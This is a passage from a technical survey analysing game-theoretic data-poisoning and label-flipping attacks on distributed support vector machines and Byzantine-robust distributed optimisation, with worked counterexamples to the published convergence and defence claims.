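Zhang and Zhu (2015), in *Secure and Resilient Distributed Machine Learning Under Adversarial Environments*, introduced the game, and they developed it in papers of 2017 and 2018. The attacker controls $V_a$ of the $V$ nodes. At each of these, he replaces every example $x_{vn}$ with $x_{vn}-\delta_{vn}$ and leaves the labels alone. (Label flipping is a separate attack.) In the two later papers, the shifts at a node must satisfy

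$$\sum_n\|\delta_{vn}\|^2\le C_\delta .$$

The attacker also incurs a penalty $C_a$ for each entry he changes in any example. The learner minimises the distributed objective with the altered examples in place of the originals, and the attacker maximises the same objective minus his total penalty.

In the game, the learner tries to lower the training loss on the altered data while the attacker tries to raise it. Zhang and Zhu, however, describe the attacker's aim as raising the learner's classification errors, which they measure on unaltered test data. An attacker can sometimes raise the training loss without moving the boundary much, for example by pushing a point that is already on the wrong side further from the boundary. The worst attack in the game may therefore not reduce test accuracy the most.

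The players' payoffs do not add up to zero because of the attacker's costs. Those costs depend only on the shifts, so subtracting them from the learner's objective as well changes all the learner's options by the same amount and leaves the best one unchanged. In the introduction's example, suppose that corrupting node 1 costs the attacker 1. The learner's 10 errors under A and 14 under B become 9 and 13, and A is still the better choice. The players' constraints are also independent of each other. The original game and the zero-sum game therefore have the same best responses and the same equilibria. Zhang and Zhu call this strategic equivalence.

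### Reducing the attack to one term

The game is still awkward to solve because every altered example has its own shift inside its own hinge loss. Zhang and Zhu replace all the shifts at an attacked node with a single vector $\delta_v$, subject to $\|\delta_v\|^2\le C_\delta$. The learner then minimises, and the attacker maximises,

$$\tfrac12\sum_v\|w_v\|^2+VC_l\,(\text{losses on the unaltered data})+\sum_{v\ \text{attacked}}\bigl(a\,w_v\cdot\delta_v-C_a\|\delta_v\|_0\bigr),$$

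where $a=V_aC_l$ and $\|\delta_v\|_0$ is the number of entries of $\delta_v$ that are not zero. Only the product $w_v\cdot\delta_v$ involves both players, and it is linear in each player's choice. Since each node has its own $\delta_v$, the attacker can work out the best shift for each node separately. Zhang and Zhu call the result a "game of games", in which a local learner faces a local attacker at every attacked node.

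In the 2018 version, the full game weights losses at clean nodes by $(V-V_a)C_l$ and losses at attacked nodes by $V_aC_l$, but the reduced game weights all losses by $VC_l$. The two match only if the attacker controls every node. The 2017 version weights all losses by $VC_l$ in the full game too, but then the coupling term $a\,w_v\cdot\delta_v$ should also have the weight $VC_l$. With one attacked node out of six, this term is a sixth as strong as it should be. The error affects the size of the attack but not the form of the solution.

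Zhang and Zhu also replace the count of changed entries in the attacker's penalty with the $\ell_1$ norm, $\|\delta_v\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes. The count jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change, which makes the attacker's problem hard to optimise. With the $\ell_1$ norm, the problem is convex and standard software can solve it.

### The attacker's best response

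With the $\ell_1$ price, the attacker's best response to a given $w$ has a simple formula. He wants to maximise $a\,w\cdot\delta-C_a\|\delta\|_1$. Each entry of $\delta$ should have the same sign as the matching entry of $w$, and it then contributes $(a|w_i|-C_a)\,|\delta_i|$. Wherever $a|w_i|\le C_a$, a change costs at least as much as it brings in, so the attacker leaves that entry alone. He divides his budget among the other entries in proportion to $a|w_i|-C_a$. His gain is

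$$\sqrt{C_\delta}\;\bigl\|(a|w|-C_a)_+\bigr\|,$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative entries become zero and the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length.

Suppose $w=(2,\,-2.5,\,0.4)$, $a=2$, $C_a=1$ and $C_\delta=4$. Then $a|w|-C_a$ is $(3,\,4,\,-0.2)$. The attacker ignores the negative third entry and chooses $\delta=(1.2,\,-1.6,\,0)$. This raises the loss by 12.8 and incurs a penalty of 2.8, so the net gain is 10, which equals $2\times\sqrt{3^2+4^2}$.

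If every weight satisfies $a|w_i|\le C_a$, the attacker does nothing, however large his budget, because the $\ell_1$ penalty grows at least as fast as his gain. In the original game, the penalty is fixed for each changed entry, so he could incur it once and move that entry as far as the budget allowed. With $w=(0.4,\,0,\,0)$, $a=2$, $C_a=1$ and $C_\delta=100$, the $\ell_1$ penalty deters him, but the per-entry penalty would leave him a gain of 7. The relaxed game therefore understates the threat from an attacker who has a large budget and faces a per-entry penalty.

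The threshold fits one of Zhang and Zhu's 2015 experiments, in which the attacker controlled all nodes. With $C_a=13$, the attacker had almost no effect on a network of 10 nodes but a significant effect on one of 20. Going from 10 to 20 nodes doubles $V_a$, which doubles $a$ and halves the largest weight that is safe from attack. At least part of the difference may therefore come from how the game weights the attack rather than from a property of larger networks.

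### An extra penalty on the weights

If changes are free ($C_a=0$), the attacker's gain at each attacked node is $a\sqrt{C_\delta}\,\|w\|$. A learner who expects the best response therefore solves a support vector machine with an extra penalty on the length of $w$. With all copies equal and the whole objective divided by $V$, the problem is

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\kappa\|w\|+C_l\,(\text{losses on all unaltered data}),\qquad \kappa=\frac{V_a\,a}{V}\sqrt{C_\delta}.$$

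The standard objective already penalises $\|w\|^2$, and the two penalties work in the same direction. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, unless $w=0$, an ordinary support vector machine would have the same solution if we lowered its constant from $C_l$ to

$$C_l\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|w\|+\kappa}.$$

The learner could thus have found the equilibrium classifier without game theory, by choosing a smaller $C_l$. A smaller constant also limited the damage in the introduction's four-point example. The game adds a way to derive the constant from assumptions about the attacker.

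The penalty can also make the classifier useless. The loss on an example $x$ falls by at most $\|w\|\,\|x\|$ when the learner moves from zero weights to $w$. If $\kappa$ is at least $C_l$ times the summed lengths of all examples, no $w$ reduces the total weighted loss by more than its penalty. The learner then sets $w=0$ and puts every new example in the same class. A positive attack penalty $C_a$ prevents the weights from all becoming zero, because weights up to $C_a/a$ remain safe from attack.

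### Saddle points and alternating moves

The reduced objective with the $\ell_1$ penalty is convex in the learner's parameters and concave in the attacker's shifts. Zhang and Zhu use von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a saddle point exists and that the order of moves does not matter, though it can in other games between learners and attackers. They add that there may be more than one saddle point. All of them have the same value and, because $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ is strictly convex, the same $w$, so only the offset and the shifts can differ.

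To find a saddle point, Zhang and Zhu let the players take turns. In each round, every attacked node first calculates the attacker's best shift against the node's current parameters, and the nodes then carry out the ADMM round described above. The only change to that round is an extra term $a\,w\cdot\delta_v$ in each attacked node's local problem. Since $\delta_v$ points roughly the same way as $w$, this term pushes the weights towards zero.

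The 2018 paper states that this procedure is guaranteed to converge for any data and network. It proves that the ADMM rounds converge to the learner's best response if the shifts stay fixed, and that a saddle point exists. It then concludes that the alternating procedure reaches that point. This does not follow, because players who keep responding to each other's last move can cycle without reaching the saddle point.

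A small example shows this happening. Two neighbouring nodes, both under attack, hold the same six points on a line. The points with label $+1$ are at 0.25, 0.25 and $-0.25$, and those with label $-1$ are at $-0.25$, $-0.25$ and 0.25. Let $C_l=\tfrac12$, $\eta=1$, $C_\delta=1$ and $C_a=0$, so that the losses and the coupling term both have weight 1. For small weights and $b=0$, the losses at each node add up to $6-0.5w$. The saddle points have $w=0$ and two shifts between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0. But the attacker's best response is $\delta=1$ whenever $w$ is positive and $\delta=-1$ whenever it is negative. If both nodes start at $w=1$ and $b=0$, each round changes their common weight to

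$$\frac{0.5-\delta+2w}{3}.$$

This gives weights of 0.5, 0.17, $-0.06$, 0.46, 0.14, $-0.07$ and so on, which eventually cycle through about 0.45, 0.13 and $-0.08$ forever. With $C_a=0.1$, the saddle point moves to $w=0.1$ and the procedure still does not settle.

In their experiments, Zhang and Zhu stop when the average risk over the last 40 rounds changes by less than 0.00001. This shows that the error rate has levelled off on average, which is a weaker condition than convergence of the parameters.

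The formula for the attacker's gain can be used to avoid the problem. If each attacked node adds $\sqrt{C_\delta}\,\|(a|w|-C_a)_+\|$ to its local objective, the attacker's moves no longer appear in the calculation. The local problem is no longer a quadratic program, but it is still convex, so the standard convergence theory for ADMM applies.

Both procedures calculate the losses from unaltered data, which a node does not have if its data have already been poisoned. When the original data are known, either procedure can forecast the outcome of an attack. A node can also run either one as a precaution, treating the data it holds as the original and guarding against further shifts of the same size, but this cannot undo a shift that has already happened.

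### Checking the reduction against its source

The step from many shifts to one comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They consider a learner who minimises only the hinge losses, with no penalty on $w$, while an opponent shifts the examples. The shifts must satisfy $\sum_n\|\delta_n\|\le c$, so the budget limits the sum of their lengths. If no boundary separates the two classes without error, this problem is equivalent to minimising

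$$c\,\|w\|+\text{losses on the unaltered data}.$$

The penalty on $w$ in a support vector machine thus has the same effect as protection against a limited amount of tampering. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) points out that most earlier robust methods changed the loss in an objective that already contained such a penalty. Zhang and Zhu's game also starts from a penalised objective, which is why its solution contains two penalties.

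In the proof, a shift $\delta$ raises the loss on one example by at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, so shifts within the total budget $c$ raise the total loss by at most $c\|w\|$. The opponent reaches this bound by using the whole budget to push one misclassified example further to the wrong side. The hinge loss is linear there, so it rises by the full $c\|w\|$. If the classes are not separable, such an example exists for every $w$ and $b$.

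Both halves place conditions on Zhang and Zhu's reduction. The first half needs a budget on the sum of the shifts' lengths. Their 2015 paper has one, but the 2017 and 2018 papers keep the same reduction while limiting the sum of squared lengths. Two equal shifts of length $\sqrt{C_\delta/2}$ use up the squared budget, and their lengths add up to $\sqrt{2C_\delta}$, but the reduced game allows only $\sqrt{C_\delta}$. With $N$ examples at a node, the attacker's shifts can have a total length of $\sqrt{N C_\delta}$. The reduced game can therefore understate the damage by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$, or about 6.3 for a node with 40 examples.

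Xu and colleagues warn that earlier robust methods produced classifiers that were too cautious because they let each example move by up to $c$ independently. If no single example can move by more than $c$, the total movement of $m$ examples is at most $c$ with a budget on the sum, $\sqrt m\,c$ with a squared budget and $mc$ with independent limits.

The squared budget also distorts comparisons between networks of different sizes. Suppose the attacker controls every node and divides a fixed total $T$ equally, giving each node $C_\delta=T/V$. The extra penalty in the reduced game is then $\kappa=C_l\sqrt{VT}$, which is about 2.4 times as large for six nodes as for one. In the full game, with the same weight on all losses, dividing the budget could only hurt the attacker, who could no longer move unused budget between nodes. So part of any apparent weakness of larger networks in this model comes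 from the reduction.

The second half of the proof needs data that are not separable. Zhang and Zhu assume this in an appendix, although they say elsewhere that they make no assumptions about the data. Because each node has its own budget, the condition must hold at every attacked node, not just for the data as a whole. It often fails at nodes with few data points. With the 57 features in Spambase, a hyperplane can separate any 58 points in general position, whatever their labels. In their 2015 experiments, Zhang and Zhu spread 600 Spambase messages over up to 20 nodes, or as few as 30 per node if divided equally.

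If the classes are separable, the formula $c\|w\|$ may overstate the damage. The introduction's four points have label $-1$ at 0 and 1 and label $+1$ at 3 and 4. If $w=2$ and $b=-4$, an attacker who can move points by a total of 1 does best to push the point at 3 to 2. This raises the loss from 0 to 1, whereas the formula gives an increase of 2. The first half of the push adds no loss because it only brings the point to the edge of the strip.

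The result holds even for separable classes whenever, at the solution of the reduced problem, each attacked node has an example inside the strip or on the wrong side. Any further push on that example counts in full toward the loss, and the same is true for slightly different $w$ and $b$. The reduced and full problems therefore agree near the solution, and since both are convex, they have the same minimum. A learner can check this condition after training.

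Zhang and Zhu's reduction is exact if the budget limits the sum of lengths, this condition holds and the weights are consistent. The attacker's gain then has the form given above, with $c$ in place of $\sqrt{C_\delta}$. With a squared budget, the largest weight that is safe from attack stays the same, because it depends only on the price and on $a$, but the size of the penalty changes. If $k$ of a node's examples are inside the strip or on the wrong side, the attacker can spread the budget over all of them and gain at least $\sqrt k$ times what the reduced game allows. A cautious learner can replace $\sqrt{C_\delta}$ with $\sqrt{N C_\delta}$, which covers every attack within the budget but usually penalises the weights more than necessary.

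## Attack experiments and four defences for the distributed support vector machine, 2015 to 2020

An attacker who poisons a node can change the labels of its examples instead of the measurements. Zhang and Zhu modelled this attack as a separate game in *A game-theoretic analysis of label flipping attacks on distributed support vector machines* (2017). They tested both attacks on the same networks in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning* (2020) and added attacks on the messages between nodes.

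### The label-flipping game

The attacker can flip up to $Q$ labels at each node he controls, and each flip subtracts $V_aC_a$ from his objective. With $z=y(w\cdot x+b)$ as before, a flip changes an example's hinge loss from $\max(0,1-z)$ to $\max(0,1+z)$, and the game multiplies these losses by $VC_l$. Flipping therefore raises the loss most for the examples that the classifier gets right by the widest margin. If three examples have $z=3$, $0.5$ and $-1$, flipping their labels changes their losses by $4$, $1$ and $-2$. With $Q=1$, the attacker flips the first. In general, he ranks the examples by the increase in loss and works down the list until he has made $Q$ flips or the next flip would raise the weighted loss by less than $V_aC_a$.

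Zhang and Zhu tested this on six fully connected nodes, each with 40 examples from two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker controlled four nodes and could flip 30 labels at each. With $C_a=0.01$, the penalty for each flip was 0.04, and the risk rose even at nodes the attacker did not control. It rose less when the attacker controlled only one node or could flip only 10 labels per node. With $C_a=5$, the penalty was 20 and the attack had no effect. A flip then benefits the attacker only if it raises the example's loss by more than $20/6$, which requires $z$ to be above about 2.3.

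Because each label is either flipped or not, the result can depend on whether the learner or the attacker moves first, so the minimax theorem that Zhang and Zhu cite does not guarantee a saddle point. Their algorithm restores the guarantee by allowing labels to be partly flipped. But the attacker's best response is still to flip whole labels, so alternating moves can cycle here too.

### Risks on Spambase

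The main tests used 240 training messages from Spambase, divided equally among the nodes. A node's normalised degree is its number of neighbours divided by the largest number it could have. The attacker controlled every node in these tests, and the risks, in per cent, were as follows:

| Network | No attack | Labels flipped | Data shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nodes, two neighbours each (degree 0.4) | 11.6 | 32.3 | 42.2 |
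| Six nodes, fully connected (degree 1) | 10.6 | 29.4 | 39.3 |
| Twelve nodes, two neighbours each | 13.5 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

About 39% of the messages in Spambase are spam, so an untrained filter that marks nothing as spam has a risk of about 39%. If the test messages had the same mix, the learner did no better than this filter under the data attack.

Both attacks were very large. The label attacker could flip half of all labels. The data attacker had a squared budget of $10^{10}$ at each of the six nodes, enough to move each of a node's 40 messages by about 15,800. Most of Spambase's features are percentages, which cannot exceed 100, so a simple range check would expose such changes. Zhang and Zhu justify having a budget by noting that large changes would reveal the attacker.

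In a smaller test from 2017, Zhang and Zhu attacked one of three nodes, each with 80 training points from two clouds centred on $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. The attack budget was $C_\delta=9{,}000{,}000$, enough to shift every point by about 335, while the centres are about 2.8 apart. They report much higher risks than without an attack, and boundaries that no longer separate the classes.

The attacker's costs should have prevented this. In this test $a$ and $C_a$ both equal 1, so weights of up to 1 are safe from attack. The learner can choose $w=(1,1)$ and $b=-4$, which puts the boundary midway between the clouds, misclassifies about 8% of new points and gives an average hinge loss of about 0.2. The learner's objective at the saddle point is no higher than it is for this classifier, and each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the saddle-point classifier gets at most about a fifth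 of the training points wrong.

The alternating procedure may explain the damage. Once one weight at the attacked node exceeds 1, the attacker's best response is a shift of length 3,000. Under the published update rule, that shift reverses the sign of the node's weights and drives their size to several hundred. The attacker then reverses the shift, and the weights swing back. If the experiment followed the published procedure, the reported risks probably reflect this oscillation rather than an equilibrium.

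In another test, Zhang and Zhu varied when the attacker started and stopped. The risk rose quickly after the attack began and slowly returned to its normal level after it ended, which they describe as resilience. But the procedure trains on the original data throughout, so the training problem is clean again as soon as the attack ends. In practice, poisoned records remain in the data until somebody repairs them.

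### Does the shape of the network matter?

Zhang and Zhu conclude that a learner should choose a balanced network, in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, with few nodes and a high degree. In the Spambase results above, the fully connected network had lower risks under attack than the one with degree 0.4. But it also had a lower risk before the attack, and the increases in risk differed between the two networks by only 1.9 percentage points for either attack. The label attack raised the risk by 21.5 points with twelve nodes and 20.7 with six. Since the attacker controlled every node, these tests cannot show whether a denser network stops an attack from spreading.

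Other tests left some nodes untouched. In a network of six nodes with 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 neighbours, flipping labels at the three best-connected nodes gave a risk of 29.5%, compared with 26.9% at the three least connected. Shifting the data at two nodes gave 36.4% and 34.6%. In 2018, Zhang and Zhu found larger differences when they attacked a single node in a network of six. They compared a star, where one hub connects to all the others, with a line, which also has five links. Besides the clouds of points and Spambase, they used images of the handwritten digits 2 and 9. The risks, in per cent, were:

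| Attacked node | Clouds of points | Spambase | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | About 16.5 | 13.8 |
| Hub of the star | 43.4 | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| Outer node of the star | 35.5 | 39.9 | 41.9 |
| Inner node of the line | 36.0 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| End of the line | 28.1 | 36.6 | 33.5 |

At the game's saddle point, however, the shape of a connected network makes no difference, because the objective does not contain the graph and the constraints require every node to have the same parameters. Each node holds 40 examples of the same kind, so an attack on the hub should do the same damage, on average, as an attack on an outer node. The differences in the table must therefore arise before the nodes reach the same parameters. The nodes also seem to have differed in the three-node test, where the attacked node had a much higher risk than the other two. That cannot happen once all three use the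 same classifier on similar test data.

The tests may still show how a constantly changing attack spreads, since a hub sends its parameters to five nodes and a node at the end of a line sends them to only one. If an attacker poisons the data once, before training, and the nodes train until they agree, the choice of links affects only how long training takes.

Another weakness in the evidence for using fewer nodes is that risk under attack rose only slightly with more nodes when the training data and the attacker's total budget were fixed. In 2018, Zhang and Zhu trained on the same 180 points with one, three or six nodes and kept the total budget at 100,000. The clean risks were 8.4% to 8.5%. Under attack, the risk was 41.7% on a single machine, 42.2% with three nodes, 43.6% with six fully connected nodes and 44.2% with six nodes of degree 0.4.

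In the reduced game, this attack makes the classifier almost useless in every network. If each class has 90 points, increasing the weights from zero lowers the total loss by at most about 255 per unit of the weight vector's length. The extra penalty $\kappa$ is larger in each case, at about 316 for one machine, 548 for three nodes and 775 for six. The learner therefore keeps only the weights that the attacker's costs protect, which are at most 0.001. The predicted class then depends almost entirely on the offset. The differences of a few points between the networks do not show which would withstand an attack that leaves the learner a usable classifier.

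Choosing the network is nevertheless the first of the four defences that Zhang and Zhu proposed in 2017. In their test, a network of three nodes with 80 examples each did better than one of six nodes with 40 each. The attacker controlled one of the three nodes or two of the six, so he could alter 80 examples in either case. But he had the same budget at each attacked node, so his total budget was twice as large against the six-node network. The reduced game also gives the attack more weight when he controls more nodes. Together, these two differences make $\kappa$ twice as large for six nodes as for three, however the nodes are linked.

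The same weighting helps explain why, in a test with a fixed attack budget, the attacker raised the risk most by splitting the budget evenly between two well-connected nodes. In the reduced game, the penalty from such a split is about 2.8 times the penalty from an attack on one node.

When nobody attacks, this defence does not reduce accuracy. With fewer nodes, however, each node must store and process more data, and extra links cost money where the nodes communicate by cable. Zhang and Zhu recommend it for networks that are easy to rearrange, such as wireless sensors in a building.

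### More training examples

The second defence is to collect more data, so that altered examples make up a smaller share. In 2018, Zhang and Zhu attacked one of three nodes that had 50 examples each, then doubled the attacked node's examples to 100 without increasing the attacker's budget. On Spambase, the risk under attack fell from 37.8% to 33.7%, while the clean risk barely changed. On the digits, it fell from 36.1% to 31.5%, but the clean risk also fell, from 18.5% to 15.7%, so more than half of the improvement may come from the general benefit of more training data rather than from the smaller share of altered examples.

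In experiments reported in 2017, extra examples helped more at the attacked node than elsewhere. A learner who does not know which node is under attack can use this only by adding examples at every node. The defence also depends on the attacker's budget being fixed. An attacker who controls a node's storage could alter the new examples as well, so the share of altered examples would not fall.

This is the only one of the four defences that can improve accuracy when there is no attack. It takes time and storage, and someone has to collect and label the examples.

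### Noise in the messages

In 2020 Zhang and Zhu also tested three attacks that, unlike those described so far, corrupt the messages between nodes. In a node capture attack, the attacker takes over real nodes and adds noise to their parameters. In a Sybil attack, the attacker creates a fake node that exchanges messages with a real one. The fake node sends the real node's own parameters back with noise added, because random numbers would be easy to spot. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts a link and adds noise to the messages sent over it.

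The tests used fully connected networks of four and eight nodes. The noise in each parameter lay between 0 and 1 for captured nodes, between 0 and 0.01 for fake nodes, and between 0 and either 0.05 or 0.02 for intercepted links. The risk rose with the number of nodes or links under attack. Once the attacker controlled more than half of them, the classifier did no better than random labelling.

Such small noise can do so much harm because it is never negative. In the two-node example from the previous section, with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$, both nodes settle at 3 without noise. If every value the first node receives is too high by $\varepsilon$, its multiplier falls by an extra $\varepsilon/2$ each round, and nothing at the other node offsets this. The multipliers therefore no longer add up to zero, and both nodes' values rise by about $\varepsilon/4$ per round without limit. With $\varepsilon=0.005$,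 the average of noise between 0 and 0.01, the values pass 4.2 after 1,000 rounds.

Zhang and Zhu did not test their defences against these three attacks.

### Verification

In the third defence, each node compares its neighbours' parameters with its own in every round and ignores any neighbour whose parameters differ by more than a tolerance $\tau$. Zhang and Zhu reason that the constraints keep all nodes' parameters close together throughout training, so a large difference reveals an attack.

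One of four nodes was attacked, and each node had 60 examples. The paper describes the network as balanced with a normalised degree of 0.4, but a balanced network of four nodes can only have a normalised degree of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With artificial data and $\tau=0.1$, the defence lowered the overall risk. An unattacked node had nearly the same risk as without an attack, but the attacked node did worse than with no defence because it no longer received good parameters from the other nodes.

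On Spambase, they compared three tolerances:

| Tolerance | Under attack | With no attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=10$ | Higher risk than with 0.1, because some false information still spreads | No cost mentioned |
| $\tau=0.1$ | Lowest risk of the three | No cost mentioned |
| $\tau=0.001$ | Higher risk than with no defence | Does not reach the risk of ordinary training |

The smallest tolerance fails because it also blocks honest nodes. The constraints make the nodes agree only at the end of training, so honest nodes can be far apart until then. In the two-node example, the nodes start at 1 and 5 and move to 2 and 4 in the first round. With $\tau=0.1$, each then ignores the other, goes back to its own best value and stays there, so they never reach 3.

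A suitable tolerance $\tau$ therefore depends on how much the honest nodes' data differ. In Zhang and Zhu's tests, all nodes drew their examples from the same source, which favours the method. Hospitals with different patients would need a larger $\tau$, which would also let more false parameters through.

### Rejection

The fourth defence looks for sudden changes during training. Each node calculates a residual, which measures how much its values have changed since the previous round. If $m_{vu}$ is the midpoint between the parameters of node $v$ and its neighbour $u$, and $\Delta$ stands for the change since the previous round, the residual is

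$$J_v=\eta\sum_u\|\Delta m_{vu}\|^2+\frac{2}{\eta}\|\Delta\alpha_v\|^2 .$$

If $J_v$ is more than $\rho$ times its previous value, the node refuses the update. Zhang and Zhu tested this on Spambase with one of four nodes under attack:

| Factor | Under attack | With no attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho=1$ | Lower risk than ordinary training | Slower convergence |
| $\rho=1.5$ | Lower risk than ordinary training | Same performance as ordinary training |
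| $\rho=100$ | Higher risk than ordinary training | No cost mentioned |

The method relies on a known result about ADMM that the sum of all the residuals never rises from one round to the next when every node follows the algorithm. No single node can calculate that sum, so Zhang and Zhu apply a looser test at each node. They claim that, for any $\rho>1$, an honest node's residual never grows by more than a factor of $\rho$ in one round.

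They suppose that one node breaks this rule and argue that its residual would then grow exponentially and eventually exceed the sum, which is impossible. But this follows only if the node breaks the rule in every round. The argument rules out endless growth but not a single jump, which can happen if the other nodes' residuals fall enough to keep the sum from rising.

Such a jump can occur with no attacker at all. Suppose four honest nodes form a line. The first three have the loss $(w-1)^2$ and start at 1, and the fourth has the loss $(w-5)^2$ and starts at 5. With $\eta=1$, the nodes take these values:

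| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Residual of node 1 | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | | |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 4 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.04 | 1.46 |

Node 1 and its only neighbour do not change in the first round, so node 1's residual is zero. In the second round, the influence of node 4 reaches node 2, and node 1's residual becomes positive. No factor $\rho$ allows a rise from zero, so node 1 rejects an honest update even though the sum has fallen by two-thirds. If it keeps its old values after each rejection, it stays at 1 permanently. Random starting values make a residual of exactly zero unlikely, but the residual of a node far from the source of new information can still jump by a large factor. This did no visible harm in the test with $\rho=1.5$, which used one network of four nodes with similar data.

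The method also misses the simplest form of poisoning, in which an attacker alters a node's examples before training and then leaves them alone. The node still runs the algorithm normally, so the sum of the residuals never rises, because that result holds for any training data. In Zhang and Zhu's game, the attacker chooses a new shift in every round, which can cause the jumps that rejection detects.

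Although their attacker knows the learner's algorithm, Zhang and Zhu did not test verification against an attacker who adapts to $\tau$, or rejection against one who adapts to $\rho$. An attacker who can send false parameters could keep them within $\tau$ of the recipient's own and still pull the network steadily in one direction. The fake nodes in the 2020 tests came close to doing this, because noise of at most 0.01 in each of Spambase's 58 parameters changes the whole vector by less than 0.08, which would pass a distance check with $\tau=0.1$. Rejection also allows gradual attacks. With $\rho=1.5$, a node accepts a residual that grows by half in every round, which makes it about 58 times as large after ten rounds.

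## From agreeing on a value to training a model among peers, 2015 to 2022

Verification and rejection require each node to judge which neighbours are lying. W-MSR avoids this judgement by discarding the most extreme values, whoever sent them. From 2015, researchers combined such filters with gradient steps so that nodes could keep learning from their own data while reaching agreement.

### Consensus with a gradient step

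In distributed gradient descent, as Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, describe it, each node first averages its value with those of its neighbours and then takes a step that lowers its own loss. If node $i$ has the loss $h_i$, the update is

$$m_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t),\qquad x_i(t+1)=m_i-\alpha_t\,h_i'(m_i),$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 and $\alpha_t$ is the step size.

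The two nodes with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$ have equal weights and a step size of 0.1. They start at 1 and 5, average to 3, and step to 2.6 and 3.4. The next round brings them back to the same two values. ADMM closes this gap with its multipliers. In this method, the step size has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, or the nodes could stop short of the optimum.

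If the weights that the nodes place on each node's value also add up to 1, the nodes converge to the optimum of the plain average of their losses. Otherwise some losses count for more than others. For example, in a line of three nodes that each average equally over themselves and their neighbours, the middle node's loss gets a weight of 3/7 and the other two get 2/7 each.

Shrinking the step size over time helps an adversarial node that keeps sending the same false value. Suppose the second node sends 9 in every round. The first node settles at about 6.3 with a constant step size of 0.1, and at about 8.7 with 0.01. If the steps shrink to zero, it ends at 9, because its own data has less and less influence on it while its neighbour's influence does not fade.

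Sundaram and Gharesifard therefore apply the W-MSR filter before the averaging and leave the gradient step unchanged. A false value that survives the filter lies between two honest ones, so it equals a weighted average of them. For example, a false 4 between an honest 2 and an honest 5 has the same effect as one-third of the 2 plus two-thirds of the 5. Each round of averaging therefore gives a weighted average of honest values alone, though the adversarial node can still influence the weights.

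### A liar with a plausible loss

No method can recover the exact optimum of the honest losses in every case, because an adversarial node can behave exactly like an honest node with a different loss. Suppose two honest nodes have the losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$, and an adversary who controls a third node wants the result to be 9. The honest gradients at 9 are 16 and 8, so the adversary needs a loss whose gradient there is $-24$, such as $(w-21)^2$. The third node follows the algorithm faithfully with that loss, and the three nodes settle at 9, the average of 1, 5 and 21.

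Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when every node is honest, a single liar can choose its result undetected, because an honest node could have had the loss the liar pretends to have. The theorem assumes that an honest loss can be arbitrarily steep. With a known limit on steepness, the other nodes could reject $(w-21)^2$ as too steep, and the liar would have less influence.

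*Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) shows that it is also impossible to guarantee that an algorithm will ignore the liars and minimise the average loss of the honest nodes. With four nodes, the proof uses the losses $(x+1)^2$, $x^2$, $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, apart from constants that do not affect the optimum. All four nodes, including the liar, follow the algorithm. The honest optimum is $-1/3$ if the fourth node is the liar and $1/3$ if the first is. The two middle nodes receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer, and any answer is at least $1/3$ away from one of the two optima.

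### What the nodes can still guarantee

Su and Vaidya replace the plain average with a weighted one. The honest nodes must agree on a minimiser of $\sum_i\alpha_i h_i(x)$, where the sum covers only honest nodes and the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. When $x$ is a single number, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest optima.

Some honest nodes may get no weight. In the four-node example, the answer must lie between $-1$ and 0 in one case and between 0 and 1 in the other, so it must be 0. At 0, the first node's loss has a gradient of 2, and the losses of the two middle nodes have a gradient of zero. When the first node is honest, 0 is therefore the weighted optimum only if that node's weight is zero. In general, with $H$ honest nodes, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $H-f$ of them have any influence.

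Su and Vaidya reach this limit on fully connected networks with more than $3f$ nodes. In one of their algorithms, the nodes first agree on a starting value. In every round, they share their gradients through the broadcast procedure from the Byzantine generals problem, discard the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest, and step against the midpoint of the highest and lowest remaining gradients. At least $H-f$ honest nodes then have a weight of at least $1/(2(H-f))$. With ten nodes, three of them adversarial, at least four of the seven honest nodes have a weight of at least $1/8$.

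In a network of seven nodes, two of them adversarial, broadcasting every node's gradient by the 1982 method takes 1,092 messages per round, compared with 42 if each node just sends its value to the others. Su and Vaidya also offer a method that needs fewer messages, in which each node finds its own optimum, takes the median of the optima it receives and joins the others in a single exact agreement on the result. In the network of ten, this method guarantees a weight for only two honest nodes.

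The filter of Sundaram and Gharesifard needs neither broadcasts nor a fully connected network. It works under the same conditions as W-MSR, such as a $(2f+1)$-robust graph if each honest node has at most $f$ Byzantine neighbours. The honest nodes reach consensus and end up within the range of their optima. No honest node adopts a value above the highest honest one. If the honest nodes have nearly agreed on a value above all their optima, every honest gradient is positive, so all the honest nodes step down. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the nodes eventually return to the range.

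This is a weaker guarantee than Su and Vaidya's, since a point in the range may reflect the losses of only one or two honest nodes. The possible error is larger still when the limit on liars applies to each neighbourhood rather than to the whole network. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a network with $3K$ fully connected inner nodes and $K$ outer nodes, each linked to three inner nodes of its own. The network is 3-robust, so the filter with $f=1$ applies. Every inner node has only one outer neighbour, so all the outer nodes, a quarter of the network, could be liars. Suppose they are honest and have the loss $(x-b)^2$, while the inner nodes have $x^2$. The true optimum is $b/4$, but any algorithm that guarantees a result within the honest range must return 0, because the outer nodes could be lying. The error is the same however large $K$ is.

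### A liar that keeps the nodes moving

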